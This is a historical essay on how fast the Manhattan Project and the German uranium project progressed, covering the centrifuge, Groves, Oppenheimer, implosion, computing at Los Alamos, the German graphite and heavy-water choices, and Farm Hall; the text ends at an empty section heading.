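Pursuing more than one route to bomb fuel protected the project against a long delay. It brought the first bomb forward very little, but nobody could have known that in 1942. In the summer of 1944, the uranium plants were failing and reactor-made plutonium had just proved unusable in the simple gun-type bomb. A project with a single route would have had no second chance before the war ended.

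The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks this kind of haste explains most of the project's cost. In his blog post *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he points out that the project's leaders repeatedly pursued several approaches at once and always chose saving time over saving money. He cites as evidence the many countries that later built a bomb, or came close, far more cheaply. He suggests that, as a general rule, the cost of a new technical advance falls exponentially over time.

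Haste certainly made the project more expensive, but the later programmes are a weak measure of how much. They began with the knowledge that a bomb would work and could choose one route from the start, so their costs reflect better information as well as a slower schedule. The Americans also could not have avoided most of the cost by slowing down. Leaving out Hanford would have saved a fifth of the money and leaving out Oak Ridge three-fifths, but the project needed at least one of them. Barak's exponential rule may be true of some technologies, but he offers no measurements to establish it for this one.

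### The centrifuge that almost worked

The project also abandoned the gas centrifuge, which later proved better than all its rivals. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube, so that the heavier uranium-238 collects at the outside and the lighter uranium-235 near the centre. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia had separated chlorine isotopes this way by the late 1930s. In 1941 the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein, *Zippe's Centrifuges*, 2012).

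Scaling up the centrifuge was difficult. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia, estimated that a plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need 40,000 to 50,000 machines, and one making 100 grams a day would need 6,000. By the autumn of 1942 Beams's machine was separating only 60 per cent as much as theory predicted, so even the small plant might require 25,000. The full-scale model at Westinghouse, the manufacturer, shook violently at certain speeds, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept breaking. The project's leaders dropped the method from their production plans in November 1942 and ended the remaining research in January 1944.

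In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, and Max Steenbeck, a German, both prisoners in the Soviet Union, made centrifuges reliable with three changes. They balanced the rotor on a needle, which nearly eliminated friction. They held it loosely so that it could find its own centre of mass instead of vibrating around a fixed axis. They also drove it with electromagnetic fields, as in an electric motor. R. Scott Kemp of Princeton, whose research Wellerstein draws on, found that these solutions all predated the Manhattan Project and mostly went back to around 1900. Kemp thinks manufacturing was good enough, and that the wartime centrifuge programme failed because it never fully developed its preliminary design.

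The centrifuge is the best evidence in the project's history that better thinking could have replaced much of the labour. Ord estimates that the mature centrifuge is about 50 times as efficient as other methods of enriching uranium. He notes that wartime teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned it, and that the American and Soviet teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

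Wellerstein blames the way the project organised its research. It tried many methods at once but gave each to one laboratory under one eminent scientist, so if that person missed the answer, nobody else was looking. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, since Columbia and Westinghouse also worked on the centrifuge, though they seem to have worked on versions of the same idea. Several organisations also worked on the barrier for K-25, and they found an answer. Extra teams are most useful when they doubt each other's assumptions. A hundred scientists who thought like Beams would have tested many more bearings, but they might all have kept trying to hold the rotor rigidly in place.

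The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argues that a working centrifuge would have produced a bomb in the spring of 1944, more than a year early. In *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a Scientific American interview about his novel on the subject, he calls Groves's preference for gaseous diffusion "a huge mistake" and says that another six months would certainly have solved the centrifuge's problems. He heard the story from Edward Teller. The novel's hero is Benford's father-in-law, Karl Cohen, who did the centrifuge calculations for Urey.

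Some evidence supports him. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, drawing on Army documents, reports that a full-scale prototype ran at close to production speed before the project ended, and that pilot units came near the enrichment that theory predicted. But these results came by early 1944, after up to fourteen more months of research on a limited budget, and they still did not amount to a factory. Groves also did not make the choice alone. Gosling records that by 26 October 1942, before the decisive meetings, Conant expected to drop the centrifuge, and two committees then agreed.

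Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle to Benford's date. Westinghouse offered to make 1,000 machines a month, starting six months after an order. If engineers had solved the problems by May 1943, as Benford supposes, the last of 6,000 machines would have arrived around the end of April 1944. At 100 grams a day, the plant would then have needed 460 days, until August 1945, to make 46 kilograms of uranium-235, the modern figure for the critical mass.

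This calculation does not rule out an earlier bomb, because better machines would have produced more and other factories could have joined in. But it does show that Benford's scenario requires a much faster production programme as well as a better bearing. The scenario also requires a bomb design that could use the uranium. Los Alamos opened only in the spring of 1943, and by Lenfle's account its gun design for uranium was well advanced by July 1944. A bomb in the second half of 1944 seems possible if someone had found Zippe's design in 1942 and the government had then backed it heavily.

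The project took 35 months from Groves's appointment to Hiroshima. Even by Benford's own date of April 1944, a bomb would have taken 19 months, a fairly modest speed-up of about 1.8 times.

### How much depended on Groves

Many accounts credit Groves with the project's pace. He was an Army engineer who had helped build the Pentagon. Wellerstein considers it plausible that he was the most "indispensable" person on the project, and Ord calls his appointment a major turning point. Both are crediting his management rather than any scientific work. He persuaded DuPont to take on work it did not want, forced the Chicago scientists to choose a reactor, and began building plants before their designs were complete.

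The strategy of pursuing several approaches in parallel predated Groves, however. Conant had already argued for it, and Bush had secured the president's support. Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, and Lawrence persuaded Groves to double Y-12. Groves's deadlines were often unrealistic. The first racetrack missed his date of 1 July 1943 by several months. Ord's list of influential people also includes Szilard, Oliphant, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, and he warns that such lists favour people whose actions are easy to see.

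The closest available comparison for Groves is his predecessor, Colonel Marshall, who had put off buying the Tennessee site. The comparison is imperfect because the project also received the highest priority for scarce materials in the month Groves took over. But Wellerstein credits Groves's drive with winning that priority, and if he is right, it counts in Groves's favour.

The United States could surely have built a bomb eventually under another officer, but it is much less certain that it could have done so by August 1945. Wellerstein thinks a few more months' delay could easily have let an invasion of Japan or some other end to the war come first. A more hesitant manager could have lost those months by waiting for a finished barrier before starting K-25.

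## Los Alamos and the implosion problem, 1943–1945

Los Alamos took only about 4 per cent of the project's money, but it had many of the best-known scientists and the hardest scientific problem. If gathering exceptional people in one place speeds up research, the effect should be easiest to see there.

Before the laboratory existed, physicists at nine institutions, from Stanford to Cornell, were studying the fast-neutron reactions that a bomb would use. Oppenheimer took charge of this work in June 1942, and his assistant John Manley spent the summer travelling between the sites. By October, its leaders had decided to bring the work together because the distance between the groups was already delaying basic nuclear measurements and would have made developing the weapon itself impossible, according to the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith,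 1961).

The laboratory also had to have a bomb ready for production by the time the factories delivered usable amounts of fissile material, so that design work would not delay the project. If the scientists finished early, they would have to wait for the plutonium.

### A laboratory that outgrew its plans

Nobody planned a large laboratory. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, and Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, give these early expectations and the later size:

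| Source of the figure | Size |
|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's first guess | As few as six scientists, or several hundred people with support staff |
| What the physicist Hugh Bradner heard when he joined | 30 to 70 scientists |
| Oppenheimer's draft plan, December 1942 | 100 people |
| The laboratory's early leaders | About 300 research and support staff |
| Actual laboratory staff, May 1945 | Just over 2,200 |

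When Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, saw the plan for 100 people at Los Alamos, he asked where the shipping clerks were. Oppenheimer replied that they were not going to ship anything. By the end of the war the staff had passed 2,500. The population of the whole site, including families and soldiers, reached about 8,750 in June 1945.

Oppenheimer knew the theory of the bomb as well as anyone, yet he badly underestimated the work needed to build one. At his meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the theorists considered the fission bomb a "settled issue" after two days. They were right about the principle, but Los Alamos then needed more than two years of measurement, chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

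By mid-1943 the laboratory had four technical divisions. Hans Bethe, a German-born physicist, led the theorists, and Robert Bacher led the experimental physicists. A third division worked on chemistry and metallurgy. The fourth, under the Navy captain William Parsons, handled ordnance and engineering and was the largest by 1944. According to Mark Chadwick's *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on the laboratory's science, the staff came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and some had been born in Germany, Hungary, Italy or France. The scientists' average age was 29 by one calculation and 24 by another, while Oppenheimer was 38 when he became director.

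Much of the growth in Los Alamos's staff came from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of enlisted men with technical or scientific training. More than 475 were there by the end of 1943, and by May 1945 they made up about half of the laboratory's staff. They included machinists, mechanics and graduate students. Many cast and tested explosives, and others ran calculating machines.

Elite scientists were scarce, but the Army could supply hundreds of trained technicians. At one point Groves wanted to put junior officers in charge of the enlisted men at the explosives sites. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran the explosives work, objected that the Army was unlikely to find young officers better trained than some of these men, and that divided authority would slow progress. He seems to have won the argument.

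### Open discussion inside a secret site

Groves wanted each person on the project to know only what their task required. He believed this protected secrets and kept people working on their assigned jobs. Many scientists thought it would slow them down. In May 1943 Bethe proposed a weekly colloquium where researchers from every division would hear about each other's problems and suggest solutions.

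Groves was disturbed when Oppenheimer used the first meeting to review the whole programme. The two men compromised by restricting discussion of work at other sites and admitting only staff with science degrees, which shut out most of the Special Engineer Detachment.

Many of the scientists later said these meetings were essential. However, Groves and David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the official history, thought the colloquium did more for morale than for spreading information. The theorist Victor Weisskopf said much the same of the Coordinating Council, a meeting of the laboratory's group and division leaders. He valued the feeling of knowing what was going on, even if it was an illusion. Higher morale may well have sped up the work, but nobody measured by how much.

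The laboratory's size created the kind of burden of consultation that Brooks describes. By November 1943 Oppenheimer was worried about relations between the divisions. That month the laboratory set up a committee to handle communication with the project's other sites. By January it also had to deal with communication inside Los Alamos, because specialisation was bringing back the problem that the scientists had moved to one place to solve.

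### Oppenheimer as director

Oppenheimer had never managed anything large. One of his friends said he could not run a hamburger stand, and the physicist Isidor Rabi thought him the most unlikely choice imaginable. Groves appointed him after failing to find anyone better. In early 1943 Manley and another physicist, Robert Wilson, pressed him to decide who would be in charge of what, and he lost his temper and swore at them. That summer he told Bacher he could not go on with the job.

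Oppenheimer's colleagues stopped him from making at least one serious mistake. He had agreed that the scientists would join the Army as officers. Rabi and Bacher threatened to stay away, and Rabi warned that none of the others would come. Groves and Conant gave way, and the University of California ran the laboratory as a civilian institution. If they had insisted on military service, they might have lost many of the people they most wanted.

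After the war Bethe, Teller and many others gave Oppenheimer much of the credit for the laboratory's success. They remembered him understanding every part of the work and appearing wherever something important was happening. Hawkins credited him with seeing that the laboratory needed unity and working to maintain it.

Thorpe and Shapin argue that the scientists at Los Alamos helped to make Oppenheimer charismatic. The laboratory was partly a university, partly an engineering works and partly an Army post, so people often disagreed about how to behave there. The scientists needed someone to speak for their way of working, and they encouraged Oppenheimer to take that role.

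Thorpe and Shapin acknowledge that nearly all the testimony in Oppenheimer's favour dates from after the bomb had worked, because security rules banned diaries. Most of it also comes from physicists, who did not all agree. Seth Neddermeyer, who led the first implosion experiments, called Oppenheimer an "intellectual snob". The historian Thomas Hughes gives more weight to the Army's engineers and to industrial companies that already knew how to run large projects. In the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023), Shapin points out that the task was enormously complex but the resources were enormous too.

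Oppenheimer probably sped up the work, mainly by keeping able and often difficult people on the same problem. No one can say how many months this saved, because there was no similar laboratory under a different director to compare with Los Alamos.

### Neddermeyer's experiments and von Neumann's visit

The laboratory first planned to use a gun for both the uranium and plutonium bombs, firing one piece of fissile material into another. Implosion was a minor alternative. The theorists had discussed an early version of it at Berkeley in 1942, but the gun looked simpler.

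In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber mentioned implosion in his introductory lectures at Los Alamos. According to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, Neddermeyer, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, seized on the idea because it would bring the material together faster than a gun could. Oppenheimer agreed to a small programme. According to the Department of Energy, Parsons gave it low priority and Neddermeyer worked in relative obscurity. In his early tests he struggled to make the material collapse evenly.

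John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician from Princeton and an expert on the physics of flowing materials, visited late in 1943. He argued that a much faster implosion would be more even and need less fissile material, so bombs could be ready sooner. This excited Oppenheimer, who asked Kistiakowsky, then Parsons's deputy, to perfect the technique. Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along, so Kistiakowsky also took over dealing with the implosion scientists.

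Neddermeyer had been working on implosion for about half a year before von Neumann contributed, but his programme lacked a convincing theoretical argument and the support of the laboratory's leaders. Von Neumann's insight supplied the argument, but he was only a visitor and was also advising several other military research centres. A theorist of his ability who was free to stay at Los Alamos from April 1943 might have raised implosion's priority several months earlier.

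### The plutonium problem

Plutonium-239 sometimes absorbs a neutron inside a reactor and becomes plutonium-240, whose atoms often split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had come fully together, and the material would blow itself apart with only a weak explosion.

Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor might contain plutonium-240. Measurements confirmed that plutonium from the trial reactor at Oak Ridge did, and by the summer of 1944 results from Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos showed that the plutonium gun would be too slow. The laboratory stopped work on it on 17 July.

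The uranium gun was still sound, but there would probably be enough uranium-235 for only one bomb by the summer of 1945. Groves told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect one or two more by the end of that year. Hanford would make enough plutonium for several bombs, but none of it would be usable without implosion.

More theorists could not have settled the matter much sooner, because the measurements needed plutonium from a working reactor. But the laboratory's leaders could have acted on Seaborg's warning by giving Neddermeyer more people in 1943.

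Ord suggests that discovering the problem late may have helped the Americans. If they had clearly foreseen it, they might have thought implosion too difficult and given up on plutonium. By the time they knew, they had already built most of Hanford and had some reason to think that implosion could work.

### The reorganisation

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks, in July 1944 according to the Department of Energy, or in August according to the official history and Thorpe and Shapin. Bacher led a new division that designed the bomb and experimented with implosion, and Kistiakowsky led another that developed the explosives. Bethe continued to lead the theorists, and Parsons concentrated on building and delivering the complete weapon.

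By July 1945 Kistiakowsky's division had 16 groups and about 20 per cent of the laboratory's 2,200 to 2,500 staff, or roughly 450 to 500 people working on explosives. His and Bacher's divisions together had almost 35 per cent, or about 800 people.

The extra people did not slow the work with too much consultation, partly because implosion involved many jobs that people could do separately, such as casting explosives, building instruments and calculating results. Some of them came from other divisions and already knew the laboratory. The enlarged staff could also build on more than half a year of serious work done since von Neumann's visit.

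The reorganisation also made the laboratory less like a university. In March 1945 Oppenheimer's managers formed the Cowpuncher Committee, chaired by Allison, to "ride herd" on the last stages of implosion. Parsons had asked for such a committee and wanted "ruthless, brutal people" on it, with the power to crush opposition. In its final months the laboratory depended on both free discussion and enforced schedules. Thorpe and Shapin observe that the scientists associated Oppenheimer with free discussion and blamed others for enforcing the schedules.

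### Calculating an implosion

The theorists could write equations for an implosion but could not solve them exactly. They had to calculate the state of the material at one instant, use the answer to calculate its state a moment later, and repeat this many times. The steps therefore had to be done in order, though people could share the arithmetic within each one.

At first, people at Los Alamos did the computing with desk calculators. In the spring of 1943 about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists, formed a computing group. Mary Frankel, its first supervisor, broke problems into parts so that several people could work on them at once. The group grew to 25 people, the largest in the theoretical division, and about half its members came from the Women's Army Corps.

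By October 1943 the group could not keep up with the calculations for the gun. Dana Mitchell, the laboratory's procurement officer, had worked at Columbia University, where astronomers used IBM punched-card machines for similar work. The laboratory ordered some at his suggestion. They arrived in early spring 1944, when the laboratory needed them more for implosion than for the gun. The timing was lucky, and the laboratory could take advantage of it only because the machines could handle many kinds of problem.

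While they waited for the machines, Richard Feynman and two other physicists tested the procedure with people. Each person did one operation, such as adding or multiplying, and passed the result along on a card. The group worked as fast as the machines were expected to. After the machines arrived, Feynman staged a race between them and the group. The two sides were nearly even for two days, until the people began to tire.

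Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training in running the machines. She had arrived in February, but the job she had come for no longer existed. Bethe arranged an interview for her with the computing group, and she wired the machines for the implosion problems and trained a crew of about 20 enlisted men and civilians. Lewis credits her timely arrival with getting the work started about a week after the machines were delivered. The crew ran them day and night, six days a week.

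The first implosion problem took three months, but later ones took about three weeks, roughly a quarter of the time. The Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes this to Feynman's improvements, but Lewis gives the enlisted men a larger share of the credit. Feynman had persuaded Oppenheimer to let him tell them what the calculations were for. By Feynman's account, they then became far more enthusiastic and began inventing better methods. One was to colour the cards so that two or three problems could run at the same time, each using machines that the others had left idle.

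The coloured cards cannot explain the whole improvement, because running several problems together increases the number finished in a month without shortening any one of them. Practice and better error handling probably helped too, and at the end of 1944 IBM delivered machines that needed fewer manual steps.

The crew finished eight problems by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945. If they finished all seventeen before the bomb test in July, they averaged one about every twelve days, which is consistent with each problem taking three weeks and about two running at once.

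This is some of the best evidence from Los Alamos on what makes research faster, because people recorded how long the work took before and after the change. The work sped up largely because it was better organised and the technicians knew its purpose. This also supports open discussion better than the scientists' fond memories of the colloquium do, though Feynman was not a neutral witness. Nobody gave the hand-computing group the same explanation, and no one seems to have checked whether it would have sped them up too.

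The calculations helped the scientists reject the bomb design they had favoured until late 1944 and choose a more promising one. Lewis also cites *Critical Assembly*, a technical history by Lillian Hoddeson and colleagues, which argues that the theorists' skill at simplifying problems was a key reason for the laboratory's speed. A full calculation could have taken far too long, and judging which details to leave out took talent that additional clerks could not have replaced.

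A faster computer would have helped as well. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours, but its builders did not finish it until the end of 1945.

### Explosive trials and the Trinity test

Kistiakowsky's staff had to make charges, set them off and examine the results, because calculation could not show whether real explosives would behave as the theorists assumed. Much of this work took place at outlying sites, and the Special Engineer Detachment provided many of the workers. The work occupied about ten times as many people as the two computing groups together.

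Hawkins and colleagues describe five methods that physicists used to observe an implosion, one of them based on X-rays. Using several methods in parallel repeated the factories' approach on a small scale. A larger staff could run more trials at once, but still had to study the results of one set before improving the next.

Under the new timetable of August 1944, implosion bombs were due in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The laboratory tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, sixteen days after that quarter ended and 364 days after giving up the plutonium gun. The bomb worked on the first attempt, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity, and the explosion confirmed the calculations.

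This was remarkably fast, given how unpromising implosion had looked a year earlier. It still took a large organisation a year of work, after several months of serious preparation.

### Did it depend on three people?

Ord thinks the implosion bomb probably could not have been built in time without von Neumann, Teller and Kistiakowsky. The evidence for his claim is much stronger for some of them than for others.

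Von Neumann has the strongest claim to having sped up the work on implosion. His visit persuaded the director, Oppenheimer, to take seriously what had been a sideline. If the laboratory had waited until July 1944 to do so, it would have started the crash effort without most of the preparation it had done by then. Von Neumann also proposed the first numerical method for calculating an implosion. The theorists initially preferred one from Peierls, who arrived with a British team in February 1944, and both men then worked with others on improvements. Someone else could probably have done the mathematics eventually, but anyone else would have been less likely to change Oppenheimer's mind so early.

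Kistiakowsky knew explosives, could run a division of several hundred people, and got on with colleagues who could not work with each other. Few people in the country could have replaced him at short notice. Even so, most of his contribution depended on that division. Extra copies of him could have led more groups, but they would still have needed workers, explosives and test sites.

The case for Teller is weak. He became the first leader of the implosion theory group in early spring 1944, but his interest in a fusion bomb distracted him, and Bethe replaced him with Peierls in July, so the group worked under someone else during the decisive year. Teller may have contributed more in conversation than his short tenure suggests, but in his list of influential people, Ord credits Teller only with early lobbying and secrecy. Ord also leaves out von Neumann. If the third place belongs to a theorist,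 Peierls looks like a better choice.

The words "in time" also make Ord's claim easier to satisfy than it first appears, because someone can be necessary to meet a close deadline while saving very little time. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, six days after the plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki. If the surrender had come on the same date anyway, a delay of one week would have made the bomb too late to be used in the war. By that standard Livesay was essential if her training saved a week, and so were Feynman and perhaps the enlisted men who coloured the cards. The deadline is less certain, though, because the surrender might not have come on that date without the bombings.

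Better scientists could also have saved only limited time at Los Alamos. The first plutonium from Hanford arrived on 2 February 1945, less than five and a half months before Trinity. If a thousand copies of von Neumann had perfected implosion by then, and this first delivery had been enough for a bomb, the test would have come about 28 months after Groves took over instead of 34, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The real limit was lower because Hanford needed more time to make enough plutonium.

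## The German uranium project, 1939–1945

Abraham Esau, head of the physics section of the government's Reich Research Council, called German experts together on 24 April 1939 to discuss energy from uranium, six months before the American Uranium Committee first met. The group became known as the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. Around the outbreak of war, the German army's ordnance office took it over and put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Its members included Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel prize-winning founder of quantum mechanics. By 1945 they had not produced a bomb, plutonium or a working reactor.

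Heisenberg did not formally lead the project, but his colleagues treated him as its intellectual head. In two reports in the winter of 1939–40, he gave the army a mostly sound theory of reactors. He also wrote that almost pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any other. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) finds that he imagined this explosive as a reactor running out of control and had not recognised that a bomb needs fast neutrons. He thought separating enough uranium-235 would take an enormous effort, and he spent much of the war on cosmic rays and elementary particle theory.

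### Small teams and rival experiments

Fewer than a hundred people worked on the German uranium project, at 22 institutes in 12 cities. About three-quarters of their work was basic science, such as measuring the properties of nuclei. The project cost about 10 million marks over six years. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks, 200 times as much, and the Manhattan Project cost roughly 500 to 1,000 times as much as the uranium project, depending on the exchange rate.

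Heisenberg's reactor team at Leipzig consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, Döpel's wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician. Heisenberg also directed experiments in Berlin, where in 1941 the armed forces drafted almost all the doctoral students working on uranium. Diebner ran competing experiments at Gottow, south of the city. The ordnance office kept reports secret even within the Uranverein and never had groups working on the same problem meet to compare results.

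Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, probably suffered most from this. In the spring of 1940 he borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide to use as a moderator. The cold would slow the neutrons further, so he would need less uranium. He asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they had, but they sent only 185 kilograms and the experiment failed. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have sustained a chain reaction.

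Germany may not have had that much available in the spring of 1940. The largest load in any German reactor experiment was 6.8 tonnes, in Berlin later that year. But during the war Germany took 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Belgium, none of which went to the project. Karl Wirtz, who worked under Heisenberg, later suggested that Diebner might have wanted the result for himself. Heisenberg said after the war that he had disliked Harteck's wish to "do the whole project at once".

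### The graphite measurement

A reactor using natural uranium at ordinary temperatures needed either graphite or heavy water as its moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Heisenberg later blamed this experiment for Germany's failure to use graphite, saying that air between the blocks had spoiled the measurement, and many writers repeated his account.

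*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) shows that Bothe's result was about 20 per cent too high, but for another reason. He calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through the graphite, using a figure for how strongly carbon scatters them. That figure, which Fermi also used, came from a 1935 measurement at Columbia and was too low. With the correct figure, the German graphite falls within the limit that one of Heisenberg's colleagues had calculated for a working reactor, but so narrowly that the reactor would have been impractically large.

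The problem with the graphite was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe each burned graphite and tested the ash for impurities. Both found less absorption than they expected, because much of the boron escapes during burning. Szilard in New York suspected this, and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the missing boron that April.

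The Americans then had better luck with materials. In the winter of 1941–42 they found a manufacturer that used an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and the government gave graphite its highest priority. Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940. According to Park and colleagues' corrected figures, Siemens's graphite had nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the graphite made for Fermi's first reactor.

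A former Siemens director told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have made purer graphite if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues think the director may have had only small quantities in mind. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk considered the rejection of graphite unjustified, but in their 2026 paper with Reed they call it correct. Popp and colleagues also date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940. If so, Bothe's experiment confirmed the choice rather than causing it.

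The German physicists understood graphite about as well as the Americans did. More physicists would not have helped much without better coke to make graphite from, though someone as persistent as Szilard might have asked Siemens for a purer product.

### Heavy water, plates and cubes

Choosing heavy water made the project dependent on a factory in occupied Norway, which at first produced 10 kilograms a month. Harteck's improvements eventually raised this to 180. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started in May 1944, used about 6,300 kilograms, or 35 months of the Norwegian factory's output at the higher rate.

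The arrangement of the uranium also mattered. Neutrons should leave the uranium quickly and slow down in the moderator before returning to cause more fissions. A lattice of separate lumps or rods allows this better than flat sheets. Heisenberg used stacks of plates for years because they made the calculations easier, while Diebner's group got better results with cubes hung on chains. Heisenberg's last experiment, at Haigerloch in April 1945, also used cubes, 664 of them, but it did not sustain a chain reaction either.

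The rival groups divided the heavy water between them. Wirtz wrote later that if they had pooled their uranium and heavy water, they could have built a self-sustaining reactor.

The German and American reactor programmes were roughly level until the middle of 1942. That spring in Leipzig, Döpel and Heisenberg measured a 1 per cent increase in neutrons in a pile with 140 kilograms of heavy water and 570 kilograms of uranium. The pile burned in June. Fermi's team passed the same point within a few months of that measurement, using 32 tonnes of graphite. By December Fermi had a working reactor, with over 350 tonnes of graphite and about 42 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide.

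### The decision of 1942

In December 1941 the German advance failed outside Moscow, and the ordnance office decided to support only research that would soon help the war effort. Its scientists reviewed the uranium project in a report dated 28 February 1942. They estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material, close to the range of 2 to 100 kilograms that American reviewers had given in November 1941.

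*When bad history meets bad journalism* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes the historian Mark Walker's account of what followed. The army's scientists wanted to move towards industrial production, but they admitted that they could not yet produce pure uranium-235 and gave no timetable. Their superiors were not persuaded and handed the project back to the Reich Research Council. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard from Heisenberg and others, concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war, and then backed the V-2.

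Wellerstein calls the army's choice "arguably a totally rational decision". He argues that the officials had a good idea of the cost, the risk and the possible reward, and that the outcome did not depend on one mistake by Heisenberg. He thinks the odd decision was the American one, to go ahead on much the same information. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), Walker also argues that the Germans had a real weapons programme and knew what they were doing.

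Popp and colleagues think the Germans knew much less. The army's reviewers praised plutonium as an explosive in their introduction and conclusion, but cited no research on it in the technical chapters, which drew on about 140 secret reports. They discussed the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but not the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed.

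Walker has also argued that nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed disagrees in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (2025), a review of Walker's latest book. Frisch and Peierls, the MAUD Committee and Compton's committee had all considered critical mass, explosive yield and premature detonation by November 1941. Reed co-wrote the 2026 paper and so is not neutral, but the documents support him.

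The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army's estimate of the critical mass was good enough to show that a bomb would be very expensive, and a better theory would not have made it cheaper. But the reviewers did not explain where their figure came from, and they had no design from which to estimate a date. A definite design and a date had won over Bush in 1941. Wellerstein explains the decision of 1942 well, but he explains less about why nobody had worked on a bomb design in the two years before that, when the army was still in charge and Germany was winning.

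Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that Heisenberg and the ordnance office deliberately avoided success so that no politician would demand a bomb. Their best evidence concerns cyclotrons, which physicists needed to make plutonium for study before they had a reactor. The United States had nine cyclotrons in 1939. Germany had one very small one, and Bothe did not get a larger one running until 1944. Heisenberg helped keep the cyclotron at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen from being moved to Berlin. He also declined Speer's offer in 1942 to build big cyclotrons, saying that Germany lacked experience with them.

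Rivalry, caution and low priority could have had the same effect. Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker also wrote in a 1940 report that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, which would be odd if he wanted the army to lose interest. The 2026 paper leaves the scientists' motives open.

### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Nine of the ten had worked on the uranium project. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first dismissed the news as the work of "some dilettante in America". He then reckoned that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, roughly twenty times the modern figure for the critical mass. Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him it would take very little. About a week later Heisenberg presented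 a better but still inaccurate calculation.

Popp and de Klerk take Heisenberg's first attempt to calculate the critical mass as proof that he had never done so before. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, attributes much of the confusion to vague BBC reports and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. Vague reports can explain why Heisenberg doubted the news, but they had no bearing on the critical mass. Hahn's objection gives Walker's explanation some support, because it suggests that Heisenberg had once had a much smaller figure in mind. Still, a physicist who had worked seriously on a bomb would be unlikely to forget something so basic.

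The recordings are less useful as evidence of motives. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle, and Erich Bagge, who had worked on enrichment, called this absurd. Wirtz thought everything would have gone well if they had started properly in 1939. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men, a number close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

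Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that the British transcribed only what they thought important and then reused the recording discs. Apart from a few passages in German, only an English translation survives. Writers on every side have found lines in it that support their views.

### Could Germany have built a bomb?

Popp and colleagues use the Manhattan Project's costs, staffing and timings to estimate what Germany could have done, with the V-2 as a guide to how much labour was available. They rule out a uranium bomb because Germany could not have afforded anything like Oak Ridge or protected it from Allied bombers. They think a few plutonium bombs were possible but very unlikely, and only if an all-out effort had started by about mid-1940. That summer, German scientists learned from a published American paper that uranium in a reactor should turn into the element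 later named plutonium. To change the course of the war, the bombs would have had to be ready by the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest.

That left about four years. The Americans took five years from the same paper to the Trinity test, so Germany would have had to be a year faster. This is conceivable, because the United States made little effort for much of the first two years. The shortage of materials was a more serious obstacle. A 100-megawatt reactor would have needed about 80 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Even the trial reactor at Oak Ridge, which ran at up to 4 megawatts, held 100 tonnes of uranium metal, and Germany produced only 13.7 tonnes in the whole war.

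Some of the émigrés expected their former colleagues to get much further than they did. Wigner warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. He was right to respect the physicists who had stayed, but he mistakenly assumed that their government was trying to build a bomb.

### The missing émigrés

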